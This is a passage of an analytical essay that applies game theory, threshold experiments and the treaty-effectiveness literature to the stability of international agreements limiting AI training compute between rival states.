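The average danger point and the loss are the same in every row. In the last row, each unit above the limit adds a 1 percent risk of losing 60, so the state that uses it gains 1 and has an expected loss of 0.6. The two states' combined expected loss is 1.2, so both would prefer to keep the limit, but each gains by breaking it. The dividing line is a range of 60 units, where a state's expected loss from one more unit equals its gain.

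A known danger point is like the single large step discussed earlier, where power and danger arrive together and fear alone can hold a state back. When the danger point is uncertain, the risk rises gradually with each advance, and fear alone may not be enough. Adding more states weakens restraint further, because each bears a smaller share of the harm it does. Barrett finds that the exact shape of the uncertainty, including whether extreme values are fairly likely, matters little. Coordination can survive if the range of possible danger points is very narrow, the loss is very large and the countries are few. AI negotiators therefore have an advantage over climate negotiators, because only a small number of states can build frontier AI.

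### Experiments with thresholds

In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested whether groups could avoid a shared loss when they knew the threshold. In their game, the source of Barrett's six-player example, each player started with €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund held less than €120 at the end, every player had a 90 percent chance of losing their remaining money. Players would each keep €20 for certain if everyone paid €2 every round, compared with €4 on average if nobody paid. Yet only five of the ten groups reached €120.

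*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports that the researchers also tried lower risks of loss and that most groups failed overall. The failures at lower risks reveal less about coordination, because with a 10 percent risk, members of a group that paid nothing could expect to keep €36 each, well above the €20 from reaching the target. Failure is harder to explain at 90 percent, and Barrett attributes it mainly to a rule that barred players from communicating. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* reports that most groups missed the target narrowly, so they paid nearly the full amount and still faced the loss.

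In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) let players communicate and varied what they knew. The 400 students played in groups of ten. Each could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to everyone in the group. If a group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. The players first proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

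In some groups the loss was equally likely to be anything from €10 to €20. In others, the number of chips needed was equally likely to be anything from 100 to 200, instead of exactly 150.

| What was uncertain | Average target proposed | Chips pledged per group | Chips bought per group | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| The loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
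| The threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

When the players knew the threshold, 98 percent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. In each of the two groups that failed in the first row, a single player bought far fewer. When the players did not know the threshold, at least three quarters broke their pledges. A group that bought 200 chips would have removed all danger and left each player with €30, compared with €16 if nobody bought any. Some players proposed a target below 200 because they thought it would be more believable and draw more contributions.

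The players did better than the theory predicts for purely selfish players, who would have bought nothing under an uncertain threshold. But most of what they bought was cheap, and it barely reduced the risk. In 16 of the 20 groups, catastrophe was certain, and in the other four it was at least 80 percent likely.

### The dividing line

If uncertainty about the threshold makes cooperation collapse, reducing that uncertainty enough should restore cooperation. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, with 500 other students and the same chips. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €0.95, which is its price minus the €0.05 it would have returned. The expected cost of holding it back is €15 divided by the width of the range of possible thresholds. The saving and the expected cost are equal at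 a width of 15.8 chips, so the theory predicts that cooperation will succeed only if the range is narrower than that.

| Chips needed | Expected cost of holding back one chip | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.00 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
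| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six other groups in the second row still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. In the last three rows, 29 of the 30 groups had no chance, and the other had a 7 percent chance. The sharp change between the second and third rows is good evidence for the mechanism, because the average threshold and the loss were the same in both and the range differed by only ten chips.

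Real uncertainty would remain when negotiations began, though a later warning might reduce it. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) studied this by having 240 people play Milinski's game with dollars and non-binding pledges. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. Others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and some of these learned a narrower range after five rounds.

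| What groups knew | Average total paid | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| $120 from the start | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| $84 to $156 after round five | $109 | 38% |
| $108 to $132 after round five | $124 | 61% |

The narrow warning increased later contributions, but with only ten groups in each condition, the improvement from 42 to 61 percent could be due to chance. The wide warning did not help. Even after the narrow warning, only two of the ten groups paid the $132 that would have made them safe. Players in a group that stopped at $120 had paid $20 each and could expect to keep only $11. If each had paid $22, they would all have kept $18 for certain.

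Other ways of coordinating help when the threshold is known. Hurlstone and colleagues describe one experiment in which rich players could use pledges to assure poor ones that they would pay more, and another in which an intermediate target halfway through the game modestly improved the odds of success. They also report that players cooperate more when the threshold is uncertain than when there is no threshold. A vague but shared fear of AI catastrophe may therefore be better than none, even if it cannot sustain an agreement by itself.

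### From student groups to states

Students are suitable subjects for these experiments because the experiments compare behavior between conditions. The students faced real incentives, understood the rules and cooperated much less when the location of the threshold was uncertain. If fear of a shared loss could keep a group cooperating however uncertain the threshold, it should have done so here, where the players were equals and knew exactly how much they would lose in a catastrophe.

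The experiments cannot show how much uncertainty is too much for governments. The line at 15.8 chips comes from the prices and the €15 loss, and nobody knows the corresponding figures for AI. Players also knew the exact odds, whereas governments dispute both the odds and the range. No player could gain lasting power over the others, which is the main temptation in an AI race.

Unlike the students, governments can inspect each other, punish violations and link AI to trade. Their losses would also be far larger, and a large enough loss restores the deterrent even when the range is wide. Barrett and Dannenberg note that climate pledges have fallen short of the agreed goal in much the same way as in their 2012 experiment. The resemblance is weak evidence, since domestic politics and the cost of cutting emissions could also explain the shortfall.

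### Limits of early warning

A warning is useful only if it arrives while there is still time to stop. The best way to learn where a threshold lies is often to approach it, and by then, as Barrett points out, stopping quickly may be very expensive or impossible. Warning methods can also miss a real threshold or signal one that does not exist.

Both problems could be worse for AI. States might have to train a system to learn that it was dangerous, so the evidence would arrive after they had crossed the threshold. In the two-state example, a warning that narrowed the range from 50–150 to 75–125 would make a limit self-enforcing, but only if the states had not already used more than 75 units between them. A compute agreement that held development back while researchers looked for warning signs would at least preserve the chance to act on them.

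### Losses without limit

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that very unlikely but very large losses could dominate all other considerations. According to his "dismal theorem", the expected gain from reducing a risk is infinite if the probability of ever larger catastrophes does not fall faster than the losses grow. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of losing 100, a 0.1 percent chance of losing 1,000, a 0.01 percent chance of losing 10,000, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total is infinite. If no loss could exceed a million, the total would be only 5.

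Barrett observes that the theorem, if it held, would make treaties unnecessary. Each country, like the world as a whole, would find reducing the threat worth any cost, even if most of the benefit went to others. Every country would therefore act at once, whatever the rest did.

The theorem depends on the assumption that losses have no upper limit. Barrett cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's objection that, for individuals, this implies life has infinite value, which contradicts how people behave. The assumption also gives poor guidance when more than one choice carries such a risk, because comparing one infinite loss with another does not show which choice is better. A government might fear unlimited losses from AI, but also from a rival's dominance or from a pandemic that advanced AI could prevent.

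A government that weighs extinction against other aims treats it as an enormous but finite loss, and the free-rider problem then returns. Barrett's calculations, which use finite losses, show that countries as a group may want far more caution while each country's own choice hardly changes.

### How better information can harm a treaty

Knowing more precisely where the threshold lies generally helps, but other kinds of knowledge can reduce the number of countries that join an agreement. *The Role of Uncertainty and Learning* (Finus and Pintassilgo, 2009) reviews work by Charles Kolstad and others in which countries do worse when they learn more before deciding whether to join.

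The ten-state game from the previous section shows how this can happen. Each state's restraint costs it 2.5 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1, so three states join and the total gain is 22.5. Suppose the benefit is really either 0.6 or 1.4, with equal probability. If the states do not find out which, they act on the average and nothing changes. If they learn that it is 0.6, five join and the gain is 17.5. If they learn that it is 1.4, only two join, because two members are enough to make restraint worthwhile, and the gain is 23. On average, learning reduces the gain to 20.25. This result depends on the values chosen, however. If the possible benefits are 0.8 and 1.2, learning raises the average gain to 25.25.

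Finus and Pintassilgo find a more persistent problem when states learn who benefits most. In their model, a state's payoff is total restraint multiplied by the value it places on each unit, minus half the square of its own restraint. Suppose four states value a unit at 1, 2, 3 and 4, but none yet knows which value is its own. Each therefore acts on the average, 2.5. Three join the treaty, and total restraint is 25.

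If the states learn their values first, an agreement among the three with the most to gain does not hold, because the state with a value of 2 would get 15.5 as a member and 32 outside. Only the other two stay, and total restraint falls to 17. All three would stay if the state with a value of 4 paid the one with a value of 2 between 16.5 and 19.5. With nine or more states, learning combined with payments can produce larger agreements than not learning, because the states that gain most have more to share.

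The published version of *The role of uncertainty and learning* (Finus and Pintassilgo, 2013) concludes that harmful learning is the exception. *Uncertainty and climate treaties* (Dellink and Finus, 2012) also reaches much more positive conclusions about learning, using a climate model with large differences between regions that allows payments.

A compute agreement might therefore be easier to sign while states are unsure who would win a race or gain most from AI. But states could still leave once they knew more, unless they stood to lose by leaving. The case for signing early is stronger if the agreement also settles how the parties will compensate those that turn out to gain least. It is not a reason to avoid research into the danger itself, since reliable knowledge of a threshold could help an agreement more than ignorance about who gains.

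### When states disagree about the risk

In the models above, every state holds the same beliefs, but governments may see the same evidence and still disagree. Finus and Pintassilgo cite Jeffrey Frankel and Katharine Rockett, who found that governments relying on different models of the economy could agree on joint economic policies that left them worse off than if they had acted separately.

With Gan's baseline values, suppose state A thinks one racer creates a 40 percent risk of catastrophe and two create a 50 percent risk, while state B estimates 20 and 40 percent. By their own estimates, A is in a stag hunt and B is in a prisoner's dilemma, so B races whatever A does. A knows this and races too, although it would have kept an agreement with a state that shared its estimates.

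Making only A more worried does not help. If A raised its estimate of the risk from two racers to 70 percent, it would prefer restraining alone to joining a race, so B could race without fearing a response. Persuading B that the risk from a lone racer is above 34 percent would turn B's game into a stag hunt too. *Against racing to AGI* argues that cooperation is realistic if the leading AI nations come to understand the risks of a race, and in this example both states have to understand them.

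States do not have to agree on the cost of catastrophe to keep a moratorium, though. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, each state has its own threshold for pausing. With a capability gap of 0.2, the leader will pause alongside the laggard however small it thinks the cost of catastrophe is, while the laggard will do so only if it puts that cost at 3.6 or more. A relaxed leader and a very worried laggard could therefore keep a moratorium, but if their beliefs were reversed, the laggard would race.

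Good monitoring also makes disagreement about the risk matter less. Aarne and Petrie assume that both players put the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent or more, and set aside cases in which everyone thinks it is low, since few states would then want an agreement. This leaves out cases in which one state thinks the risk is high and the other thinks it is low. In their formula, with winning worth 1.5, a state that sees a 10 percent risk complies if the first defector has less than a 74 percent chance of winning. For a state that sees no risk, the limit is 67 percent. Both would therefore comply if detection were fast enough to keep the defector's chance near 50 percent. But the formula gives mutual restraint the same value whatever a state believes about the risk, and a government that thought AI was harmless might not want restraint.

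A government cannot easily persuade its rival of a danger by warning it, because the government would benefit from slowing the rival down even if the danger were imaginary. Evidence that the rival can reproduce with its own systems is more convincing. Disagreement about the danger can also allow a conditional bargain, in which both sides accept a strict limit that applies only if agreed tests reveal a certain danger. Suppose the limit would reduce B's payoff by 10. If B thinks there is a 10 percent chance of triggering it, B expects to lose 1. If A thinks the chance is 60 percent, A expects protection in most of the cases it fears. They can both gain from signing, provided they trust the tests and get the results before the danger arrives.

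### Could an agreed limit replace a known danger point?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two AI firms always know where the safety threshold is. Pacing can survive there even if the risk rises smoothly from zero past the threshold, as long as it rises steeply enough, because each firm races after a rival that pulls ahead. Rivals that can watch and respond to each other therefore don't need a sudden jump in risk to keep pacing, but in this model they do need to know where the safe level is.

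States could set their own limit. They might ban systems able to carry out AI research without people, for example, or training runs above a certain size. A capability limit is closer to what they fear, but developers may not know what a system can do until they have trained it. A compute limit is easier to check before training, but it allows more capable systems as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a given capability halved every year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP three years from now would achieve what takes eight times as much today.

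With either limit, states know what counts as a violation and when to respond. They also have an obvious point to coordinate on, as many of the students did with the equal share of 15 chips. But signing a treaty does not change where the danger begins, so a state may pass an agreed limit and suffer nothing, whereas it would bring the catastrophe on itself by passing a known danger point.

In the last row of the two-state example, each unit above the limit brings a state a gain of 1 and an expected loss of 0.6, so the treaty would need a penalty of more than 0.4 per unit to deter violations. A more cautious limit needs a larger penalty for the first units above it. If each state could use only 20 units, the first 10 units above the limit would add no risk, and the penalty alone would have to deter states from using them. But that margin would give inspectors a chance to discover a violation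 before it became dangerous. The cautious guess of 10²⁴ FLOP in the 2025 draft involves the same trade-off.

An agreed number is also easier to change than a natural threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that climate negotiators wanted scientists to set the threshold because a political choice would not be credible. Governments adopted a goal of 2°C in Copenhagen in 2009 and, according to Hurlstone and colleagues, were already discussing 1.5°C a year later. A compute limit must also be adjustable, but each revision gives a state that wants a higher limit an opportunity to ask for one.

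Barrett jokes that a doomsday machine would solve the climate problem by setting off a catastrophe as soon as the concentration of greenhouse gases reached a fixed level. Thomas Schelling told him of a similar idea from the nuclear age, when some people briefly speculated that the atmosphere could withstand only a certain number of nuclear explosions before one destroyed all life. Schelling thought that if anyone could establish that number, countries should set off enough bombs to come close to it, so that nobody would dare to use another.

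Barrett advises relying on measures that work without a known threshold, such as trade restrictions and technical standards that become more valuable as more countries adopt them. The MARPOL treaty used such standards to limit oil pollution from tankers. Chips with built-in verification could spread in the same way if the largest markets and data centres accepted only chips that met a common standard. Each state would then have a commercial reason to adopt them, whatever it believed about where the danger begins.

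## Which assumptions the stability results depend on

The models described so far differ in many details but share several assumptions. If one of these assumptions is wrong, treaties could be more or less stable than the models predict.

| Assumption | Results that rest on it | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Each state acts as one rational player | Deterrence by retaliation; signals of intent | A company can provoke retaliation against a government that meant to comply; political change can open talks or end an agreement |
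| A limit on compute limits capability | Fixed training limits; Gan's closing dates | States have less time to respond, and more of them can violate the agreement |
| A successful breakout brings a decisive, lasting lead | The baseline prisoner's dilemma; the limits of retaliation | Racing alone is less tempting |
| The chosen payoffs are realistic, and states maximise expected value | Every numerical threshold | Aversion to catastrophe favours restraint; aversion to domination favours racing |
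| States find the better equilibrium | Every finding that an agreement can hold | States race although they could have kept an agreement |

### States as single players

Private companies train the most capable American models, so a US government that signed a compute agreement would depend on those companies to carry it out. Suppose a country has five leading companies, and each has a 3 percent chance per year of exceeding the limit without its government's knowledge. The chance that at least one does so is 14 percent a year. A rival that discovered the violation could not easily tell whether the government had ordered it, so the effect would resemble a false alarm. In the earlier calculation, a false alarm rate of 10 percent kept both states racing in 17 percent of years.

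A government that considers only its own companies could choose the wrong rule for them, because the rule also affects the danger from its rival. Gan simulates a rule that slows the leader's development whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling. The rule lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent when there is no rival, but it raises the total risk from 80 to 97 percent when a laggard is racing. This is because it delays the leader late in development, which lets the laggard catch up when AI is most dangerous. Limiting research to 5 percent of computing power throughout and giving 25 percent to safety lowers the total risk to 41 percent.

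Companies may also resist an agreement. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists their political influence among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett considers this influence reversible but thinks society's growing dependence on AI would be harder to undo. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more hopeful about companies in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND essay collection. They propose an "AI cartel" of states and firms that would enforce standards separating military from civilian AI. Firms would join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from large markets. These incentives give firms more reason to accept a standard that lets them keep selling their products than to accept a halt to developing new ones.

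Domestic politics can also help states reach an agreement. Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that political upheaval in one state makes arms control more likely because its rivals become less sure what it wants. States that trusted each other start to hedge by writing down what they had left informal. States that expected cheating start to think cooperation is worth the risk, but only with intrusive monitoring.

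An example shows how both can happen. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to a state, mutual racing 0, and restraint against a cheating rival −10. Exchanging reports costs 0.5 and halves the loss from cheating. Full inspections cost 3 and prevent the loss entirely. The state's best choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to comply:

| Chance that the rival complies | Best choice |
|---|---|
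| Above 90% | Informal restraint |
| 50–90% | Agreement with self-reporting |
| 30–50% | Agreement with full inspections |
| Below 30% | No agreement |

A fall from 95 to 80 percent and a rise from 10 to 40 percent both produce a written agreement. If the United States and China start near the bottom of the table, an American election could make an inspected agreement more attractive to Beijing, even if nobody there knew what the new president would do.

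Vaynman's main example is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. In late 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers noted that Ronald Reagan was politically weak at home, and in September 1987 American officials were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Both governments signed the treaty that December. The case is not decisive, because Coe and Vaynman attribute the same treaty to a fall in the perceived danger of inspections. The theory also concerns signing, and a later government with different preferences could withdraw.

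### Whether a limit on compute limits capability

A limit on training compute restrains AI only as long as dangerous systems need more compute than the limit allows. Better algorithms and data steadily reduce the amount they need. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses threefold, at which a training run that needed 10,000 chips would need only about 1,000 two years later. The highest of these estimates, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, is for how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Epoch AI calculates a rate of 2.23-fold a year from the results of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which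 studies algorithms alone.

The table applies these rates to the 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues, which bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP but lets anyone keep 16 H100 chips unmonitored. At a typical 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second each, 16 chips perform about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year, a fifth of the limit.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What 10²⁴ FLOP is worth after two years, in today's FLOP | Months until 16 chips can match today's limit in a one-year run |
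|---|---|---|
| 2.23× | 5 × 10²⁴ | 24 |
| 3× | 9 × 10²⁴ | 17 |
| 10× | 10²⁶ | 8 |
| 60× | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 5 |

The last column shows how soon small clusters could do what now requires a monitored site. It does not predict a catastrophe, because models at today's limit are not the ones the drafters fear most. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that falling compute requirements also increase the number of actors able to violate an agreement.

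These rates come from a period when compute was growing rapidly, and a limit might slow them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If the largest gains appear only at scale, much of the measured progress came from building bigger models. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, also assume that investment in compute drives algorithmic progress, so progress slows when investment grows more slowly.

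The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. The experiments on the transformer used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the results were extrapolated to runs 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI wrote in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and it thinks better data is the more likely cause. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities using 3 percent of its training compute. A limit on new training would still let developers distill from existing strong models.

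Progress could even accelerate under a limit if AI systems did the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. Acceleration sustains itself only if the share of research tasks that AI can do and the work it gets out of each chip both double more than once each time cumulative research effort doubles. The paper estimates 3.45 doublings for the share of tasks, measured by the limit that the remaining human tasks place on research, and 1.07 for the work per chip, with a 95 percent range of 0.45 to 2.52.

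Both conditions held in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. He warns against reading this figure as a probability, and his model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, a requirement that could slow progress. If both conditions did hold, freezing the world's stock of chips would not keep the response window open, although it does in Gan's model.

Barnett concludes that governments would also need to restrict research for restraint to last more than a few months. Inspectors could interview researchers, and few people can advance the frontier, so a rival might notice if they disappeared into a secret project. That method would fail once AI could replace those researchers. The compute limit would also stop working if someone trained a dangerous model before it took effect, because a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Revising the limit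 more often would help with gradual progress. Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal to revise compute thresholds as often as every couple of months, compared with yearly in Miotti's draft.

### Whether a lead would be decisive

Many arguments for racing assume that the first state to build superintelligence could dominate the others permanently. James Fearon disputes this in the RAND collection. A nuclear-armed state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion by far richer states. AI would remove that protection only if it enabled either a perfect defence or a first strike that destroyed every weapon.

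Fearon thinks neither is likely. Nobody can rehearse a first strike, and many things would have to go right for it to succeed. The weaker state could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, randomize its plans, or smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities. Even a brilliant weapon design would need factories and a trained military. *Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, also questions whether the winner of such a race could dominate everyone else.

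Other analysts disagree. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews both sides. Some writers fear that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make a missile defence that never fails. Others think spies would soon erase any lead. No one can test these claims yet, because the systems do not exist. Fearon's argument also applies only to states with nuclear weapons and is mainly about conquest and coercion, so a government might still race for economic or technological dominance.

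The dispute matters because a small change in the prize can change the game. In Gan's baseline, a lone racer gets all of strategic control. Suppose it gets only a share w, and the restraining state keeps the rest. Then T = 3.2w and S = 0.6 + 3.2(1 − w), while C and R stay the same:

| Lone racer's share of control | T | C | R | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.20 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.60 | Prisoner's dilemma |
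| 85% | 2.72 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.08 | Chicken |
| 70% | 2.24 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.56 | Restraint always best |

The prisoner's dilemma disappears when the share falls below 87.5 percent, and the temptation to race alone disappears below 78 percent. Between those thresholds, a state still gains by cheating, but monitoring cannot deter it because the victim would rather wait than restart. A large enough reduction in how decisive a lead is therefore helps, but a smaller one may not.

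Doubts about decisive advantage also weaken one argument for restraint. Katzke and Futerman fear a race partly because a rival might attack the leading state before it finished, but a rival that expects to remain secure has less reason to attack. The risk of losing control of AI does not depend on who would win a war, and Fearon takes no position on it.

Leaders' beliefs may matter more than the facts. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that a state might attack out of fear of a disarming first strike even if such a strike were impossible. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's statement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but judge that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. If one government expected a lone racer to get everything and the other expected it to get 70 percent, the first would be in the top row of the table and the second in the bottom row.

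Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period before artificial general intelligence when states cannot judge each other's capabilities. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. By that reasoning, a long pause could prolong the dangerous period unless inspections reduced the uncertainty. Miles Brundage argues in the same volume that speed itself causes the danger, because it leads developers to neglect safety and security.

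### Payoffs and attitudes to risk

Nobody has measured the payoffs in these models. Gan's baseline, for example, assumes that control is worth four times as much as survival. With the other values unchanged, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only when that ratio is above 2.67. It is Chicken when the ratio is between 2 and 2.67, and restraint is always best when it is below 2.

The models also assume that a government cares only about the average result. Racing alone in Gan's baseline is a gamble, with an 80 percent chance of 4.2 and a 20 percent chance of −0.8. Mutual restraint offers a 90 percent chance of 2.8 and a 10 percent chance of −0.2. Consider a cautious government that would accept a certain 1.2 in place of an even chance of 5 or nothing. Economists can represent its preferences by replacing each result x with 1 − e^(−x/2). The table gives the certain payoff that each type of government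 would consider as good as each gamble:

| | T | C | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about the average | 3.20 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Cautious | 1.85 | 2.20 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

The cautious government exercises restraint whatever its rival does, but only if it regards destruction as much worse than domination. If life under a dominant rival were worth nothing to it (Y = 0), the same degree of caution would leave it in a prisoner's dilemma.

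Governments do not know the probabilities either. Economists call a dislike of unknown odds ambiguity aversion, and one way to model it is to assume that a government judges each choice by its worst plausible result. Suppose a government thinks the risk from racing alone could be anything from 0 to 40 percent, and the risk under mutual restraint anything from 5 to 15 percent. Under the worst estimates, its payoff is 2.2 from racing alone and 2.35 from mutual restraint, so it prefers restraint, although the middle estimates favour racing. But if it applies the same rule to its rival's behaviour, using the baseline risks, it assumes that the rival will race. Its payoff is then 1.0 from racing and 0.6 from restraint, so it races.

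In this example, ambiguity about the technology's danger favours restraint, but ambiguity about the rival favours racing. Inspections mainly reduce the second kind, so governments that dislike unknown odds could find an inspected agreement more attractive than the standard models predict, provided they fear the technology more than each other.

Modellers could make their uncertainty clearer by reporting ranges, as Tadepalli does. He draws each input from a range of values and finds that the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about his result, more than any other input. Treaty modellers could similarly vary Y, Z and the three risks together, though the ranges would still be judgements.

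### Finding the better equilibrium

Most of the results establish only that states could keep an agreement. To keep it instead of racing, which also remains an equilibrium, they need enough confidence in each other. In Gan's model, the amount needed depends on the level of monitoring:

| Findings per month | Payoff if both comply, after costs | Trust each state needs to comply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.032 | 1.64 | 100% |
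| 0.040 | 1.42 | 64% |
| 0.050 | 1.15 | 43% |
| 0.056 | 1.00 | 36% |

The first row shows the monitoring level that both states prefer in Gan's model, because it is the cheapest that deters cheating. At that level, a state that is certain its rival will comply is indifferent between complying and cheating, so any doubt makes it race. Paying for more monitoring lets a state comply despite some doubt, but uses up the gains from cooperation.

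This also shortens the agreement. Suppose each state must be willing to comply when it thinks its rival is only 50 percent likely to do so. The laggard's response window must then be at least 9.5 months instead of 6.9. In Gan's example, the window falls to that length around month 9, so the agreement would last about half as long as the baseline's 18.9 months.

Signing can create some of the necessary trust. At 0.050 findings a month, each state pays 1.35 in advance. A state that paid and then cheated against a complying rival could expect only 0.86 overall, compared with 1.0 for refusing to sign. Signing would therefore make sense only for a state that intended to comply and expected its rival to do the same. This argument holds only if monitoring is fairly high, since cheating after signing would still yield 1.64 at the cheapest level. It also fails if a state secretly values a breakout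 more than in the baseline.

The experiments described earlier give mixed evidence about whether players reach the better outcome. Most groups avoided the shared loss when they could talk and knew the danger point, but pairs of benign players who tried to build trust in steps often ended up in conflict.

### What treaties have achieved

The record of real treaties offers a rough check on these models. A 2022 review in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* examined 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Poirier and Hoffman, who co-wrote the review, summarise its findings in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims, but treaties on security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises and maritime issues had no measurable effect overall.

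The difference is broadly what the theory of self-enforcing agreements would predict. If one country breaks a trade agreement, its partners lose money and can withdraw the same benefits in return. If a government mistreats its own citizens, other governments lose little and have less reason to respond. A compute agreement would resemble a trade agreement in that each party would have a strong interest in the other's compliance, but unlike a trade violation, a compute violation could be secret and its effects permanent.

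Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design feature that seemed to make treaties more effective, while oversight and transparency did not. This is a reason to doubt proposals that specify inspections in detail but leave the response to a violation vague. Inspections may still help when a response is likely, since monitoring in Gan's model deters cheating only if the victim will act on a finding.

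Treaties negotiated in larger forums tended to achieve less, possibly because the need for consensus among many countries weakened their terms. This is a reason to begin with the United States, China and the main chip suppliers. The reviewers also found larger effects at signing than at ratification or entry into force, and suggest that negotiations themselves change how governments behave. If so, talks could help states settle on mutual restraint before any inspections began.

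It is uncertain how far these results apply to AI. Governments choose which treaties to join, so a treaty may look effective because its members already intended to comply, or ineffective because they joined when a problem was getting worse. Researchers may also find no effect because the data are weak, especially in security, where they cannot easily observe the war or arms race that a treaty prevented. The review also excluded bilateral arms control treaties, including the 1987 US-Soviet missile treaty, which is among the closest precedents for an agreement between Washington and Beijing.
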